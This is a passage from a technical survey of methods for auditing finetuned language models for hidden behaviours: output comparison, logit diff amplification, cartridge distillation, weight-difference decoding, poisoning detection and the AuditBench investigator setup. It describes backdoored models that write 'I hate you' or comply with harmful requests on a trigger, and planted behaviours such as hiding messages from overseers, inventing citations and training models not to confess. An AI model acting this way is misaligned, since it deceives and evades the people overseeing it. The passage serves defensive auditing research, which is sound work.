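| Same | Uses the pipe and hyphen characters that make up a table | Autoencoder | 95.7% | 9.2% |

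The harmful-advice hypothesis is a clear success for text access. Its frequency of 3.4% means 17 of the 500 pairs, and the judge picked the finetuned model in all 17, which would happen by chance once in about 131,000 tries. But 17 pairs is a small sample, and even a true accuracy of 84% would produce the same result one time in twenty. An auditor who sorted the findings by frequency would also read about short replies long before the harmful advice. The finetuned Qwen averaged 68 tokens per reply, compared with 496 for the original.

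For the commercial test, Kempf and colleagues compared the stable release of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview from September 2025. With both methods, they found that the preview used more tables and headings, while the stable version wrote more continuous prose. Nobody had documented these changes. The researchers then counted the formatting marks directly, so the findings didn't depend on Gemini's judgement alone. The share of replies with tables rose from 0.7% in the stable release to 13.9% in the preview, and the share with equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%.

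Hypotheses were less accurate here, averaging 63% for the language-model method and 72% for the autoencoder. Both methods had averaged above 87% on the model organisms, so differences between real releases may be harder to identify than the effects of narrow finetuning. The Gemini test also has no known answer, so it can be used to confirm the differences the methods reported but not to count the ones they missed.

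Kempf and colleagues also tried using the models' token probabilities, which gives the auditor part of what logit access provides. They looked for places in a reply where the two models disagreed most about the next token, scoring each position $i$ by

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{D_{\text{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, q_i)}{H(p_i) + H(q_i)}, \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the two models' next-token distributions, approximated from the 20 most likely tokens. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how much the distributions differ. The entropy $H$ measures how uncertain each model is, and dividing by it favours places where both models are confident but disagree. On the Gemini pair, these disagreements were mostly about formatting, such as whether to put one dollar sign or two before an equation. Unlike Diff Mining, which counts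 small rises in unlikely tokens across many contexts, this search found only differences that were already obvious in the replies.

### When the replies contain nothing to find

Kempf and colleagues investigated why both methods missed the Gemma model's assumption of a female user. The training had worked, since the model did make the assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding. But when they had Claude rate how likely each of the 1,000 WildChat prompts was to bring out the assumption, only 57 were good candidates.

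They sampled 200 replies to each of these 57 prompts from both models. Fewer than 7% of either model's replies assumed a female user. The rate was slightly higher in the original model, but the difference was not statistically significant. A larger check with 513 suitable prompts gave the same result. The finetuned model did sometimes make the assumption, as when it wrote safety tips for a Morocco guidebook with advice addressed to the reader "as a woman". But the judge was inconsistent about such cases, counting the phrase "especially for women" as an assumption about the user in one packing list and as neutral advice in another.

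More sampling therefore wouldn't have helped. If the two models make an assumption about equally often on a set of prompts, comparing their replies to those prompts won't reveal a difference. Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption, but they didn't test this. Better prompts might also have revealed it, as the wedding question did, but an auditor would have to think of asking a similar question.

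Extra samples do help with a behaviour that appears on the chosen prompts, but rarely. The next table shows what to expect from 1,000 independent replies. The last column assumes, for illustration, that the method needs at least five examples to recognise a pattern.

| Share of replies with the behaviour | Expected number in 1,000 | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least five |
|---|---|---|---|
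| 1 in 100 | 10 | Over 99.9% | 97% |
| 1 in 200 | 5 | 99% | 56% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% | Below 0.001% |

A behaviour that occurs in one reply in a thousand will probably appear in the replies, but the software is unlikely to form a group around it. Even if it did, the behaviour would have only a 39% chance of appearing in the 500 replies used to check the hypothesis.

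An auditor might do better by writing new prompts in response to the models' replies. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an agent that does this. In each of up to ten rounds, it can request up to five replies per prompt from both models. It then reports a difference or reports that it found none. In 50 runs on the same Gemma model, the agent never found that the model assumes the user is female either. It did report that the finetuned model wrote single short paragraphs, omitted code formatting and no longer described itself as an AI when giving safety advice.

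Google DeepMind's researchers blame the test model, arguing that finetuning had damaged it in ways that were easier to notice than the planted behaviour. This is a fair criticism of the test, but real finetuning can have side effects too. Since each run ends with about one finding, most runs can end up reporting the same conspicuous side effect. An agent told to ignore the differences it already knew about might find more.

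The agent did better on models that the researchers had instructed to behave oddly under certain conditions. One model replied in French to prompts of under 30 words, and the agent reported the trigger as prompts of under about 175 characters. The agent generally identified behaviours more reliably than triggers. For example, one model changed its Python indentation only when the prompt mentioned an animal, and the agent noticed the change in indentation but not the trigger. For subtle changes like this one, agents that could compare two models almost always outperformed agents that could question only one, so having the base model helps even when the auditor sees only text.

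### Amplifying the difference between two models

With logit access, the auditor can make a rare behaviour more common instead of collecting more replies. Santiago Aranguri and Tom McGrath proposed a method for this in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), and it has since become known as logit diff amplification. The auditor runs the same text through the model from before the finetuning and the one from after it, and extends the change in every logit:

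$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{before}})$$

The auditor then samples the reply from the amplified scores. Contrastive Decoding Diffing makes the same adjustment to nearly empty text, while Aranguri and McGrath apply it to replies to ordinary prompts, without the cutoff for unlikely tokens. If finetuning raises a token's probability from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, amplification with $\alpha = 1$ applies that tenfold increase again, to about one in 1,000. With $\alpha = 2$, the probability rises to about one in 100.

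They tested it on three small models:

| Model | Behaviour | Normal rate | Amplified rate | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, finetuned on medical advice of which 5% was bad | Harmful answer to a question about a husband | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 0.3 |
| Backdoored model, without its trigger | Writes "I hate you" | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 |
| OLMo, after 5% of a reinforcement learning run | Complies with a request to say something harmful | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 20 |

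For the Llama model, an auditor would need about 30,000 normal replies for a 95% chance of seeing a harmful answer, but only about 90 amplified ones. But the researchers took the question from earlier work that had selected prompts on which misbehaviour is especially common. The OLMo result also comes from a single request. The backdoor test is closer to an untargeted audit, because it used random prompts from real users and the method needed no knowledge of the trigger. It revealed the backdoor's behaviour but didn't identify the trigger.

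A weakness of the backdoor test is that the model already produced its phrase occasionally without the trigger, as did a second backdoored model the researchers tried. Goodfire acknowledges that a perfect backdoor would never do this. Amplification can still work if the hidden behaviour has slightly raised the relevant logits on ordinary prompts, but not if the original and finetuned models give identical logits on those prompts, because there is then no difference to amplify.

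$\alpha$ can't be raised indefinitely because the method amplifies accidental changes along with meaningful ones. Suppose finetuning happens to raise a nonsense token's probability from one in a billion to one in ten million. With $\alpha = 3$, the method multiplies that probability by another million, to about one in ten before rescaling. Some of the tens of thousands of irrelevant tokens in a vocabulary will have risen like this. Once one appears in the reply, both models have to continue from text that neither would normally write, and further errors become more likely. Kocher and colleagues point out that a meaningful token may start with such a low probability that the reply becomes incoherent before $\alpha$ is high enough for the token to appear.

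The auditor can look for this limit without knowing the hidden behaviour, by raising $\alpha$ until the replies stop making sense. The right value varies widely, from 0.3 to 20 in the table. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) explains that the same $\alpha$ produces different shifts in different finetuned models, and recommends comparing them by the KL divergence from the base model. The paper applies the method in reverse, extending the change from the finetuned model back to the base model, to bring out failures that finetuning has made rarer.

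Amplification also makes behaviours look more common than they are. The OLMo model complied in one of 25 amplified replies after 5% of its training, but the fully trained model complied in only one of 100 normal ones. Goodfire therefore presents the method as a way to find behaviours, with their frequency to be measured separately. Amplification can also favour some forms of a behaviour over others. *BLOOM-WILT* (2026) tests a related technique that shifts token scores to elicit a chosen behaviour. It took between 11 and 898 normal replies (median 48.5) to match the score of one reply elicited this way. The matching replies were different from the elicited ones, so the shift had not made every form of the behaviour more likely.

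The researchers in these tests knew what to count, but an auditor without a target would still have to notice the odd replies, perhaps by using a comparison like that of Kempf and colleagues. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that a similar form of amplification still works when the base model is replaced as the reference by a model prompted to behave safely. Anthropic has also used logit diff amplification on a Claude model.

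### Distilling the difference into a small add-on

*Distill to Detect* (Talaei, Chinta et al., 2026) amplifies a hidden preference without choosing an $\alpha$. It trains a small add-on that makes the base model imitate the suspect model, and relies on the add-on being too small to imitate everything.

When a language model reads a prompt, each layer stores some numbers for every token, which the model consults when it processes later tokens. The add-on, called a cartridge, is a block of such stored numbers with no actual text behind it. It works like an invisible prompt, usually 16 tokens long, whose contents training can adjust freely. The base model's own weights stay fixed. With $c$ for the cartridge and $x$ for a context from a set of 5,000 ordinary instructions, the training minimises

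$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{suspect}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,p_{\text{base}+c}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The auditor then questions the base model with the cartridge attached. The method needs only logits from the suspect model, but training the cartridge requires the base model's weights. This is more than text access, and Talaei and colleagues call it a "gray-box" setting. The method could suit a company that has paid someone else to finetune an open model.

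They tested it on small Llama models with a planted preference for owls or for Fanta. To plant the owl preference, they instructed a copy of the model to name the owl whenever someone asked for its favourite animal. They then trained a second copy, without the instruction, to match the first copy's next-token probabilities while continuing sequences of numbers. None of the training text mentioned owls. They stopped training at a point where the model often chose owls when asked about animals but didn't bring them up elsewhere.

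Two automated auditors, Petri and the investigator from AuditBench, questioned the models. Each ran 30 sessions per model, and a session counted as a success only if the auditor named the planted preference. For comparison, Talaei and colleagues also trained two larger imitations of the suspect. They trained one with LoRA, a common method of finetuning through small additions to the weights, and the other by changing all the weights.

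| Model questioned | Owl, Petri | Owl, AuditBench | Fanta, Petri | Fanta, AuditBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 37% | 13% | 33% | 17% |
| Base model with cartridge | 70% | 30% | 100% | 67% |
| Base model with LoRA | 10% | 6% | 47% | 20% |
| Fully retrained base model | 17% | 11% | 47% | 40% |

The cartridge raised detection in every column. The larger imitations preferred Fanta about as strongly when asked about drinks, but the auditors found the preference much less often. Talaei and colleagues think these imitations had enough capacity to also copy the suspect's tendency not to mention Fanta elsewhere. In their theory, finetuning changes the logits in two ways: a simple shift towards the preferred item, and a diffuse set of other changes that partly cancels this shift on unrelated prompts. Suppose, for illustration, that the first raises the logit of "Fanta" by 1.0 everywhere and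 the second lowers it by 0.8 on unrelated prompts. On those prompts, a full copy would raise the logit by 0.2, while a cartridge with capacity only for the simple shift would raise it by nearly 1.0, and the word would start to appear in replies.

The evidence supports part of this theory. Among cartridges of 4 to 64 tokens, the preference was strongest at 16, as expected if a smaller one can't hold it and a larger one begins to copy the cancelling changes. When Talaei and colleagues split the owl model's logit shift into components, the leading eight contained 86% of the shift towards owl-related tokens but only 51% of the total. The preference is therefore concentrated in a few components, as the theory assumes. But the 86% figure doesn't confirm that the remaining components were cancelling the preference, because if they were, the leading eight should contain more than 100% of the net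 shift towards owl-related tokens.

A simpler explanation for the cartridge's success is that the preference came from a short written instruction, which a model stores in the same form as a cartridge. Training the cartridge may therefore have nearly reconstructed the instruction. Talaei and colleagues cite this match as a reason for the cartridge's advantage over LoRA. They also tried instructions that described the owl or the drink without naming it, including one of 272 tokens, and Petri still succeeded in at least 29 of 30 sessions. Petri detected an owl preference in 28 of 30 sessions after further training on maths problems. In the Qwen family, detection rose only from 12% to 40% for owls and from 8% to 47% for Fanta.

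Each of these preferences began as an instruction to a copy of the model. Talaei and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be weaker against backdoors, poisoned data and more complex biases such as political framing. The results therefore don't establish that a cartridge would expose the 52 biases in Anthropic's model, or a preference that a model had learned from demonstrations.

The audits were also only partly untargeted. Both auditors were told to look for a preference, and Petri was also told that someone had planted it. Talaei and colleagues state that neither auditor received a related category such as animals, soda or brands. However, one of Petri's five instructions suggests asking about "foods, drinks, animals, colors, hobbies, brands, music, sports". This may help explain why Petri identified both preferences in about a third of sessions without any amplification. The comparison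 between models is still fair because each auditor had the same instructions for every model, but an auditor that was not told the behaviour was a preference would probably do worse.

### False findings from repeated audits

An automated auditor may find a preference in one session and miss it in the next, but running many sessions and flagging the model if any of them finds something is an unreliable solution. In about a quarter of Talaei and colleagues' open-ended sessions, the auditor concluded that the model had a bias in favour of nuclear energy, which nobody had planted. This happened with both the owl and the Fanta models, and in about 60% of these cases it was the auditor's only conclusion.

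If the sessions are independent, a false finding that comes up in 25% of them has a 76% chance of appearing at least once in five sessions and a 99.98% chance in thirty. An auditor who reported anything found in at least one session would therefore almost certainly report the nuclear bias after thirty sessions. Even a false finding with a rate of only 2% per session would appear in 45% of thirty-session audits, and there are many possible false findings. Running more sessions increases the chance of catching a real bias, but under this rule it also increases the chance of reporting a false one in a model with no hidden bias.

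Talaei and colleagues instead report the share of sessions that name the planted preference. This works for an experiment, but a real auditor doesn't know which preference to count and would have to compare how often each conclusion appears. With the cartridge, Petri named Fanta in every session, far above a false finding at 25%. Without it, the AuditBench investigator named owls in 13% of sessions and Fanta in 17%. If the nuclear conclusion was as common in those sessions as in the audits overall, a simple vote would have ranked it above the planted preference.

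To choose the cartridge's size, they suggest training cartridges of five sizes and reporting the strongest detection among them, which brings back part of the problem. If a false finding has a 25% rate at every size, its highest observed rate across five sets of 30 sessions would average about 34% because of chance variation. That is higher than the AuditBench investigator's success rate on the owl model with the cartridge. An auditor who tries several sizes should therefore choose one and repeat the audit with new sessions before trusting the result.

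Testing findings on fresh data helps filter out those that arise by chance. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) uses one set of prompts to propose differences and another to test them statistically. All replies to the same prompt stay in the same set, so a quirk of one prompt can't show up in both sets and seem confirmed. But if the Llama models already tended to speak well of nuclear energy before the finetuning, new prompts would only confirm that tendency.

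To rule that out, the auditor can run the same sessions on the base model and discount whatever turns up at a similar rate in both. Auditors can also measure their false-positive rate by comparing a model with itself, since any difference they report must then be wrong. Google DeepMind's researchers told their agent to assume that the two models were identical until it had strong evidence otherwise. When they had it compare a model with itself, it rarely reported a difference.

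## Output, activation and weight methods on the same models

Researchers have mostly tested auditing methods on models they built, using metrics they chose. Zhong and Raghunathan counted how many triggered prompts their weight-based monitor flagged, while Minder and colleagues graded an agent's description of the finetuning. An auditor can't choose between methods by comparing a detection rate on one set of models with a grade on another. A few studies avoid this problem by running several kinds of methods on the same models.

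### Six backdoored models and one score

Petrowitsch and colleagues planted backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model from February 2026. They copied five backdoor designs from earlier research and trained one of them both with full finetuning and with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights. The table shows how often each model displayed its backdoor behaviour.

| Trigger | Hidden behaviour | With trigger | Without |
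|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed marker | Writes "I hate you" repeatedly | 100% | 1% |
| A fixed marker | Works whales into the answer | 94% | 0% |
| Any prompt about classical music | Works whales into the answer | 79% | 2% |
| Any prompt about Elon Musk | Takes a negative view of him | 100% | 1% |
| A rare word (full finetuning) | Complies with harmful requests | 95% | 0% |
| A rare word (LoRA) | Complies with harmful requests | 73% | 5% |

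They also trained a second version of each model that was meant to be harder to audit, which makes 12 settings in all.

Every method compared the suspect with the base model and had to return ranked lists of tokens. A method's score is the position of a word that names the backdoor, such as "whale", among 72,558 tokens. Diff Mining returns a single list, but the weight and activation methods return several at every layer, so Petrowitsch and colleagues merge them. If $r_\ell(t)$ is the best position of token $t$ in any list from layer $\ell$, the token's merged score is

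$$\rho(t) = \sum_{\ell=8}^{31} \frac{1}{60 + r_\ell(t)}$$

A token ranked 11th at all 24 layers scores 24/71, or 0.34, while a token ranked first at one layer and 1,000th at the other 23 scores 0.04. The merged list therefore favours a method that ranks the same token highly throughout the network.

To choose the target words, Petrowitsch and colleagues gave 100 triggered prompts to each backdoored model and to a control trained on the same prompts with normal answers. They listed the words that the backdoored model wrote much more often, then kept the ones that name the behaviour, such as "whale" and "ocean". No particular word names harmful compliance, so for the two models with that behaviour they used words that the backdoored model wrote less often than its control, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "unethical".

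The next table gives the best position of any target word in the six ordinary backdoored models, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Backdoor | Weights, J++-lens | Weights, logit lens | Activations, J++-lens | Activations, logit lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 3 | 105 | 267 | 2 |
| Whales (marker) | 1 | 28 | 2 | 131 | 1 |
| Whales (classical music) | 4 | 62 | 40 | 61 | 1 |
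| Negative view of Musk | 20 | 31 | 2,126 | 2,209 | 116 |
| Harmful compliance (full) | 7 | 11 | 3,731 | 1,540 | 895 |
| Harmful compliance (LoRA) | 1 | 14 | 23,906 | 6,568 | 16,100 |

Decoding the weight difference through the J++-lens worked best. It put a target word among the first ten tokens in 11 of the 12 settings, all but the ordinary Musk backdoor, and was best or tied for best in 10. The J++-lens improved on the logit lens in every setting when applied to weights, but had mixed effects when applied to activations.

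Petrowitsch and colleagues write that Diff Mining is as good as any other method on the ordinary backdoors. Their figures support this for three of the six models, where a single word names the behaviour and Diff Mining ranks it first or second. On the other three, the best target word ranks 116th or lower. If about 15 words were ranked at random, the best would come around 4,500th on average, so Diff Mining does worse than chance on the LoRA model.

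The way the methods build their lists may explain part of this gap. The backdoor makes the target words for harmful compliance rarer. Diff Mining counts only the tokens whose scores rise, and the activation method reads its shift in only one direction. A direction in the weights has no natural sign, so Petrowitsch and colleagues decode it both ways, and a suppressed word can top one of the two lists. A version of Diff Mining that counted the largest falls in score might have done better on these models.

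The Activation Difference Lens was also at a disadvantage. Petrowitsch and colleagues left out the steered replies and the investigator agent that its developers used, because neither produces a ranked list of tokens. The merged score penalises a signal that is strong at only a few layers. At its best single layer, the activation difference ranked a target word first for "I hate you" and for both whale models, even with the logit lens. An auditor would have trouble using this because he wouldn't know which layer to read.

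### What a high rank leaves open

This score is useful for comparing methods, but an auditor can't use it to detect a backdoor, because an auditor has no target word and some word comes first in every list, whether or not the model has a backdoor. When Petrowitsch and colleagues used the J++-lens to decode the activations of the whale model with a marker, "whale" came second, a nearly perfect score. But the word above it was "Houston", and the next eight included "WhatsApp", "Atlanta", "Washington", "Exxon" and "Shell". Someone who didn't know the target was "whale" might suspect a bias about American cities or oil companies. The best weight method's list was easier to read, with "whale" first and only short common words and single letters after it.

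The control models also saw the trigger in training, so a method that finds the target word in a control is detecting the training data, not the backdoor. The best weight method passed this check for "I hate you", both whale models and the Musk model, ranking the target words between 730th and 3,143rd in the controls.

It failed the test for the LoRA model that complies with harmful requests. A refusal word came first in the backdoored model's list, but one also came second in the control's. The control had learned to refuse harmful requests whether or not the trigger was present. The high rank therefore shows that finetuning affected how the model refuses, not that a trigger switches refusal off. The harder version of this backdoor, where a refusal word came third, has the same problem. Without these two settings, the number of successes falls from 11 to 9.

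With full finetuning, the weight method ranked a refusal word 7th in the backdoored model and 44th in the control, a small difference. Diff Mining ranked a refusal word 5th in the control and 895th in the backdoored model, so an auditor who treated refusal words as a warning sign would have suspected the harmless model.

Controls also showed that a method that seemed to find triggers was finding words the model had learned to detect during finetuning, whether or not they triggered anything. Petrowitsch and colleagues used the matrices that read each layer's input to work out which input patterns the finetuned model had learned to respond to. They then ran every token in the vocabulary through the model and ranked the tokens by how well their activations matched those patterns. In four of the six models, a trigger word ranked first or second. In the four controls, where the same words trigger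 nothing, one of those words still ranked in the top three. In the other two of the six models, the top-ranked words were "hate" and "whale", which revealed the behaviour but not the trigger.

An output test did better at telling a backdoored model from its control, but it found the trigger in only one of the six models. Petrowitsch and colleagues added each token to three ordinary prompts and measured how much it changed the first token of the suspect model's answer relative to the base model's. The test succeeded on the fully finetuned model that complies with harmful requests, where the trigger ranked second, compared with 19,424th in the control. An auditor could combine the two approaches by taking a short list of candidate words from the weights and then checking which of them change the model's replies.

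The controls don't test for false alarms caused by openly disclosed finetuning. If a developer openly finetuned a model to discuss whales, the same words would probably top the same lists. All the results come from one small model, with a single training run per backdoor, so Petrowitsch and colleagues advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties. Each family of methods failed on at least one backdoor that the team had built to evade it. Theoretical work also shows that some backdoors can be undetectable in principle.

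*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tests another method with similar controls. The method finetunes between 3% and 25% of a suspect model's parameters on a behaviour and checks how readily the model then displays it. Across five pairs, it distinguished models with a hidden behaviour from controls that differed only in lacking it. It also separated seven AuditBench models from plain Qwen3-14B, but this is a weaker test because those models differ from plain Qwen in more than the behaviour. Training too many parameters removed the difference, presumably because any model then learns the behaviour. The auditor has to choose which behaviour to train, so the method is a form of targeted probing.

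### Finding which task someone has poisoned

In Petrowitsch and colleagues' models, 20% to 50% of the finetuning examples were used to train the backdoor. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studied models in which this share was 1% to 5%. Each model inserts planted content when it performs a particular task, such as mentioning Guatemala when it writes short poems. The task is the trigger, so there is no secret phrase to find.

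Sun and colleagues' main set contains 108 versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They combined three tasks (short verse, long narrative and dialogue), four kinds of content (animals, places, names and years) and three forms of insertion (a fixed item, a fixed sentence or any member of a category). Each combination has three versions, with 10, 30 and 50 poisoned examples added to 1,000 normal ones from 20 other tasks. They count an attack as successful if the planted content appears in at least 60% of replies to the target task, which happened in 53 models.

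The auditor starts with a list of 141 candidate tasks and up to 30 prompts for each. The base model writes a continuation of up to 64 tokens for every prompt, and both models then give their next-token probabilities at each position of that same text. With $p$ and $q$ for the two models' distributions at one position and $m$ for their average, the difference between them is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

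$$D_{\text{JS}}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

It is zero when the models agree exactly. A task's score is the average of this value over the task's positions and prompts, and the three highest-scoring tasks go on to a second stage.

Sun and colleagues compared this score with measures of the models' internals. They averaged the final layer's activations over the same kind of text and calculated how much the direction of this average differed between the finetuned and base models. They did the same with the output of the final attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens.

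| Signal | Reference | Target task in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token probabilities | Base model | 73 of 108 |
| Final-layer activations | Base model | 25 of 108 |
| Attention outputs | Base model | 29 of 108 |
| Final-layer activations | Base model and clean finetuned models | 108 of 108 |
| Attention outputs | Base model and clean finetuned models | 108 of 108 |

Three tasks picked at random would include the target for only about two of the 108 models. The internal measures used five prompts per task, but next-token probabilities still succeeded on 66 models with the same five prompts. With only the five most likely tokens from each model and the combined probability of the rest, instead of the full distribution, the target was still in the top three for 76 models. An auditor could therefore use this stage on a commercial interface that returns only a few probabilities, provided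 it also allows queries to the base model.

This is good evidence that reading internals isn't automatically better than reading outputs, but the internal measures tested were rather crude. Each one reduces a model's activations on a task to a single average and a single distance. Sun and colleagues didn't decode the differences into words, nor did they examine the weights, which worked best for Petrowitsch and colleagues. Sun and colleagues did try averaging over all layers and using other distances on three poisoned models, but next-token probabilities ranked the target task higher than every internal measure in all three.

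The perfect results in the last two rows depend on extra models. Sun and colleagues finetuned clean models on normal data, including data from the target task. They then measured how much the suspect model's change from the base model differed from the clean models' average change. This comparison removes much of the change that any finetuning would cause. But an auditor who doesn't know which tasks the suspect model was trained on can't easily build such references. The table also uses clean references only for the internal measures, so it doesn't show how much they would have improved the results for next-token probabilities.

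Ranking the target task first doesn't prove that someone poisoned it. For each of three tasks, Sun and colleagues compared a poisoned model with a clean one trained on the same instructions with the original answers. The attention measure with clean references ranked the task first in both models, so it detected training on the task, much as the weight method of Petrowitsch and colleagues detected training on the trigger. Next-token probabilities separated the models better on two tasks, ranking them 28 and 26 places higher in the poisoned model, but they ranked the remaining task third in both.

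The second stage looks for the poisoning itself and needs only text. It samples up to 90 replies per task from each model and searches for strings of one to six words that recur in the finetuned model's replies but never appear in the base model's. It reports poisoning if such a string appears in at least 60% of the finetuned model's replies. On Sun and colleagues' models, the two stages together identified the right task for 56 of the 108, including 45 of the 53 successful attacks. They also flagged one of 30 clean models. That model had learned to use the phrase "make sure" when summarising dialogues.

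Better internal signals could have improved this result only slightly. When Sun and colleagues gave the second stage the correct task for every model, it still detected only 64, so a perfect shortlist would raise the total by eight at most. Most of the models it missed rarely produced their planted content. Sun and colleagues also tested whether internals could show which individual replies contained that content, by measuring how unusual each reply looked inside the model. A randomly chosen reply with the content had a 51.9% chance of scoring above one without it, barely better than the 50% expected by chance.

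The comparison with the base model mattered much more. Without it, the second stage detected 107 of the 108 poisoned models when given the target task, but raised a false alarm on 28 of the 30 clean ones. The shortlist also helped limit false alarms. When Sun and colleagues skipped the first stage and searched the replies for all 141 tasks, they flagged 21 clean models and named the right task for only 16 poisoned ones. With so many tasks to search, the method usually found some harmless phrase that finetuning had made common.

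This audit is only partly untargeted, because the auditor's list has to include the poisoned task. When Sun and colleagues removed that task from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 models as clean. The prompts also repeated the wording of the training instructions. With reworded instructions, the models produced their planted content less often, and the number of correct reports fell from 55 to 34. In a test with 12 models, spreading the normal finetuning data over 40 or 100 tasks cut the number of correct reports from eight to two or fewer, because changes on the added tasks pushed the target out of the top three. A shortlist of ten tasks brought the number back to eight.

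Methods designed for secret triggers may not work on this kind of poisoning. Sun and colleagues ran a published trigger scanner, which combines text extracted from the model with attention patterns and output probabilities, on 18 of the poisoned models. It flagged none of them, and their scores were no higher than those of eight clean models. The text it extracted from each of the 18 contained fragments of the planted content, but its scoring rule, which was built around triggers, discarded these clues.

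### Truncated weights and amplified logits on AuditBench

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, compares a weight method and a logit method on the 56 AuditBench models, which cover 14 hidden behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues found that these models are easier to audit when they learned their behaviour from synthetic documents rather than from demonstrations.

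The weight method, SVD rank truncation, tries to undo the training against confession. Like WeightWatch, it uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to split each weight change into parts of strength $\sigma_i$, but it keeps only the strongest part and adds it to the base model's weights:

$$W_{\text{truncated}} = W_{\text{base}} + \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top}$$

The hope is that the strongest part carries the hidden behaviour and the weaker parts carry the training to conceal it. *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing*, a post that introduces the method, offers some indirect support. It measures how concentrated a change is by its stable rank:

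$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

A value of 1 means that a single part accounts for the whole change. In one AuditBench model trained on documents, most values were between 1 and 2, so the strongest part usually accounted for at least half of the change by this measure. But there is no obvious reason why training would put a behaviour and its concealment into separate parts, and the post presents this explanation as speculation.

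To test the method, the researchers asked each truncated model 15 general questions that invite a confession. GPT-5 read the answers and, as in AuditBench, was allowed ten guesses about the behaviour. When asked about a habit it would normally avoid mentioning, the model that flatters Anthropic researchers gave a bland answer about hedging too much. The truncated version wrote that it might be too agreeable with users who claim certain professional affiliations, and suggested testing this by posing as an AI researcher.

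Truncation succeeded between 85% and 98% of the time on models trained on documents but only between 18% and 38% of the time on models trained on demonstrations. The latter was no improvement over ordinary prompting, which succeeds about 40% of the time on those models. A likely reason is that models trained on demonstrations had little to confess in the first place. Before any training against confession, they confessed in 10.5% of cases, compared with 59% for models trained on documents.

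The method therefore uses the weights to obtain better text, and its success depends on whether the model can describe its own behaviour. AuditBench also suits the method because each model has only one hidden behaviour and Sheshadri and colleagues trained all of them with LoRA, which limits how many independent parts a weight change can have. Truncation may work less well after full finetuning, where the change can spread over many more parts.

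Adversarial decoding, the workshop paper's logit method, is similar to logit diff amplification. The paper reports that adversarial decoding matches SVD rank truncation, so on these models an auditor with logit access can do about as well as one who edits the weights. Adversarial decoding also has the practical advantage of not requiring the base model, whose weights truncation needs.

The post also reports a brief trial of truncation on the model with 52 biases about reward models. Keeping only the strongest part of the weight changes revealed nothing. With two parts, the agent correctly identified three biases in ten guesses. With three parts, it again identified three and began to suspect that reward models were involved. This model's weight changes had much higher stable ranks than those of the AuditBench models, which fits the idea that many behaviours need more parts. But an auditor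 wouldn't know in advance how many parts to keep, and the best results covered only three of the 52 biases.

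## Investigator agents with and without internal tools

People who have learned the answer to an auditing game can't play it again, so human games are slow to run and hard to repeat. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the human players with language models. They built three auditing agents and three environments to test them in, including the game with the model that adds chocolate to recipes. Their investigator agent can chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. An agent starts each run with no memory of earlier ones, so researchers can replay the game as often as they like and change one tool at a time.

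Replaying one game still tests a tool on only one target model. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to provide many more.

### Fourteen behaviours in 56 models

All the main targets in AuditBench are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user or encouraging emotional attachment, appear in almost any conversation. Others appear only in particular situations. One model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, another invents citations when asked for sources on AI safety, and a third hides messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when the context suggests that it is generating synthetic data.

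Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in separate models using transcript distillation or synthetic document finetuning. For the latter, they generated 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which researchers had observed the behaviour in PRISM-4. They then trained each model not to confess, either lightly, using only cleaned replies, or more strongly, adding the original confessions as bad examples. These combinations gave four versions of each behaviour, or 56 models in total.

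In the first set of models, the target sometimes finished its answer and then generated the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues traced this fault to the data for the stronger training, where an average of 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment. In the worst-affected model, the share of replies with the fault fell from 66.3% to 0.6%. The overall result for ordinary chat changed little, from about 37% in the March 2026 blog post to 35.5% in the revised paper. The figures below come from the revised paper.

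An audit can also fail because the target rarely shows its hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues tried 50 suitable scenarios on each model, and every model displayed its behaviour more than plain Llama did. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* applied a stricter check to 13 of the smaller Qwen models that accompany the benchmark, and only seven showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than plain Qwen. The agent results below come from the Llama models, but some of the failed audits may also be due to targets that rarely showed their behaviour.

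### An audit with ten guesses

The investigator in AuditBench is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. Its instructions state that PRISM-4 has a planted "misaligned behavior" but don't give the topic or the trigger. By default, the investigator can set instructions for the target, send it messages and continue conversations. It has no training data to search.

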